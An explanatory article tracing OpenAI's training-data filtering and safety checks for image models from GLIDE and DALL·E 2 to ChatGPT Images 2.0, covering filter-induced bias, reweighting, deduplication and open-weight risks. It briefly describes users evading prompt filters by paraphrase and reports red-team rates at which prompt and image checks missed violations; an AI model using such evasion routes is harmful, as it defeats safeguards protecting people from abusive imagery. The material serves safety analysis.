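OpenAI checked the filters by training two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The GLIDE paper didn't include this comparison. It still doesn't show how removing images of people affected GLIDE (filtered), because these filters targeted other content.

The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, but filtering also had a side effect that OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

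OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filters would remove more images of women. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. To measure the effect, OpenAI compared how often selected words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

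These figures confirm the direction of the bias but don't fully explain the CEO pictures. If the original captions had mentioned women and men equally often, filtering would have reduced the women's share from 50% to about 48%, which is too small a change to turn a majority of men into almost all men. The filters may have removed far more images of women from some settings than from others, which a count over all captions wouldn't show. OpenAI also doesn't say how many CEO pictures it looked at.

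### How reweighting works

OpenAI kept the filters as they were and gave some of the remaining images more influence in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting the error on each dog picture twice restores the balance, because the model learns as though it had seen every dog picture twice.

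Real images don't come with a list of the groups that a filter has thinned out, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the imbalance. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had the classifier guess which dataset each one came from. The weight of an image *x* is then:

weight(*x*) = *P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*)

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data and a 0.2 probability of coming from the filtered data. The image's weight is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like this one are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so counting each remaining one four times makes up for those the filter removed.

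The formula gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs fell from half of the data to a third, so their weight is 1.5. Cats rose from half to two thirds, so their weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A strong one could learn the filter's exact rule and recognise which images had passed. With 5% of the data removed, each of those images makes up a slightly larger share of the filtered set, by the same factor of 1/0.95. A strong classifier would therefore give them all a weight of 0.95, leaving the balance between them unchanged. A weaker classifier distinguishes only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to the remaining images in a category that lost many.

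After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their values in the unfiltered data. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights, and its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias. Because the goal was to match the unfiltered model, which already drew more male CEOs than female ones, reweighting could remove only the bias that the filters had added.

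The reweighting method also would not have helped GLIDE (filtered) draw people. It gives more weight to images that remain after filtering, and GLIDE's filter was meant to remove every image of people.

### Copied images and duplicates

OpenAI's internal predecessors to DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which raised questions of copyright and, for photographs of people, privacy. OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from the training data, ranked them by similarity to the original images and inspected the closest matches. It found a few hundred copies.

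Nichol and colleagues had found no copies when they tested GLIDE (filtered) on 30,000 prompts. At a rate of 300 in 50,000, the test should have produced about 180 copies, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The model's small size or its separate dataset may explain the difference.

Nearly all the copied images were simple vector graphics, and all of them had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might include separate drawings of the same clock at one, two and three o'clock. So OpenAI decided to find groups of similar images and keep one from each.

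To find duplicate images, OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and compared only those in the same cluster, because comparing every image with every other would have meant checking hundreds of quadrillions of pairs. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this method needs about a thousandth of the comparisons. In a trial on a small part of the data, it found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters.

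The boundaries move when the clustering starts from a different random sample, so OpenAI used five clusterings and found 97% of the pairs. If each clustering had missed 15% of the pairs independently, all five together would have missed fewer than one in 10,000. They missed 3%, which suggests that some pairs are likely to be separated wherever the boundaries fall.

Removing duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter, nearly five times as much as the safety filters did. OpenAI worried that this would harm the model, since some duplicates, such as pictures of one clock at different hours, might teach it to draw the time. But when OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with the duplicates and one without, human judges slightly preferred the one without.

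OpenAI found no copies when it repeated the test on that model with 50,000 prompts. It also compared each generated image with the entire training set, whereas the GLIDE test had compared it only with the image paired with its prompt. By the 3/*n* rule, this result puts the rate of copying below about 0.006%, if the search would have caught any copies.

The post doesn't discuss how this finding fits with reweighting. Giving an image a weight of 4 is roughly like training the model on it four times, and the images that the earlier models copied were repeated ones.

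### Access through OpenAI's own service

People could use DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI, which let the company check requests, change the rules and close accounts. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of the researchers' main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed, and the preview began with about 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists. They could use it only for non-commercial purposes.

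OpenAI published a system card, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, with the preview. It covers misuse, which GLIDE's model card had not discussed. In a passage that the AI Incident Database quotes, OpenAI warns that without sufficient guardrails, models like DALL·E 2 could produce a wide range of deceptive content and affect how much people trust what they see.

On 18 May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users had made more than 3 million images by then. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than one in 6,000 of the downloaded or shared images, though this counts only what OpenAI detected among a small group of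 invited users.

OpenAI asked early DALL·E 2 users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. It later let testers create and share faces of people who don't exist, after adding measures to block images of public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. For GLIDE (filtered), OpenAI had addressed the same concern by removing all images of people from the training data.

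In July, OpenAI opened a beta version to a million people from the waiting list. Admitting that many at the rate set in May would have taken 19 years. Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) reports that users received 50 free credits at first and 15 a month afterwards. Each credit covered three or four images. Users could also now sell the images they made.

Because OpenAI ran the service, it could also correct biases without retraining the model. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for prompts such as "firefighter", which mention a person but no race or gender. With this technique, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI writes only that it works "at the system level", but researchers who experimented with DALL·E 2 noticed that it seemed to be adding words such as "black"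 and "female" to their prompts, which would produce such an effect. Someone running downloaded weights could leave out a step like this.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites research in which people got past DALL·E 2's safeguards and produced some sexual content. But it reports no evidence that anyone had succeeded in using the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent.

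### From filtered data to checks on every picture

OpenAI still filtered the training data for DALL·E 3, which it added to ChatGPT in October 2023, but it used the narrower filters described earlier. ChatGPT could also refuse or rewrite requests, classifiers and blocklists screened prompts, and another classifier checked the finished images.

Early trials showed why checking prompts was not enough. In more than 100,000 requests to an early version, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, and the model sometimes drew such people when the prompt didn't name them. Users could also get around a forbidden word by describing what the thing looks like, such as "red liquid" for blood.

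The classifier for sexual content in finished images reused part of GLIDE's people filter. It also relied on CLIP embeddings and could examine three square crops from each image. Instead of averaging the crops, OpenAI now scored each one and used the highest score. On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, this raised the number caught from 41 to 50.

By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, and OpenAI writes that the model's biases resembled those of DALL·E 2. OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions to prompts that didn't specify what people looked like.

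OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes checks on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures, but does not mention filtering the training data. The main worry, also raised in the GLIDE paper, is that without safeguards the model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing.

OpenAI tested the checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It ran the prompts in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

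| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

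In both modes, just under 1% of all images broke the rules and escaped the checks. The thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones, but the checks missed a larger share of those images. An automated grader decided which images broke the rules, so any violation it missed counted as safe. The prompts were also much more hostile than ordinary use, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive a forbidden image.

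OpenAI now also checks whether the model's pictures could help a novice make dangerous substances, a risk that doesn't depend on realism. In a few cases, a bioweapons expert judged the pictures, which could be infographics, accurate enough to do so. OpenAI responded by applying a biological safety policy to all of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Filtering for models that anyone can download

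Developers who publish weights can't rely on checks like these, because users can run the model without them. This soon mattered with Stable Diffusion, an open-source image model that followed DALL·E 2. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew write in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that people could easily use it to make sexual images of specific people for blackmail or harassment. Its developers trained it on parts of LAION's dataset.

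OpenAI had warned in its system card for the preview that demonstrating DALL·E 2 could lead others to invest more in similar technology, even if the preview itself did no harm. Competition also influenced OpenAI's timing. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers were excited to release DALL·E 2 because they saw others catching up.

Some developers of open models did filter their data. The developers of one openly available model that Hall and colleagues tested excluded explicit material before training it on about 5 billion images. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey of the field, still gives GLIDE as its example of reducing harmful output by filtering training data.

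*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how developers filter image datasets, revisits the more drastic step of removing people altogether, as a possible defence against AI-generated sexual images of children. Deleting every abusive image from a dataset would not be enough, because a model can combine what it learned from harmless pictures of children with what it learned from adult sexual content. A model trained without images of people would learn neither, and would also be less useful for making deepfakes of politicians. According to the study, however, automatic detectors could not guarantee to remove everyone from a large dataset. Even a perfect detector would control only the data that the original developer uses, and others could still retrain a released model on different data, as LAION did with GLIDE (filtered).
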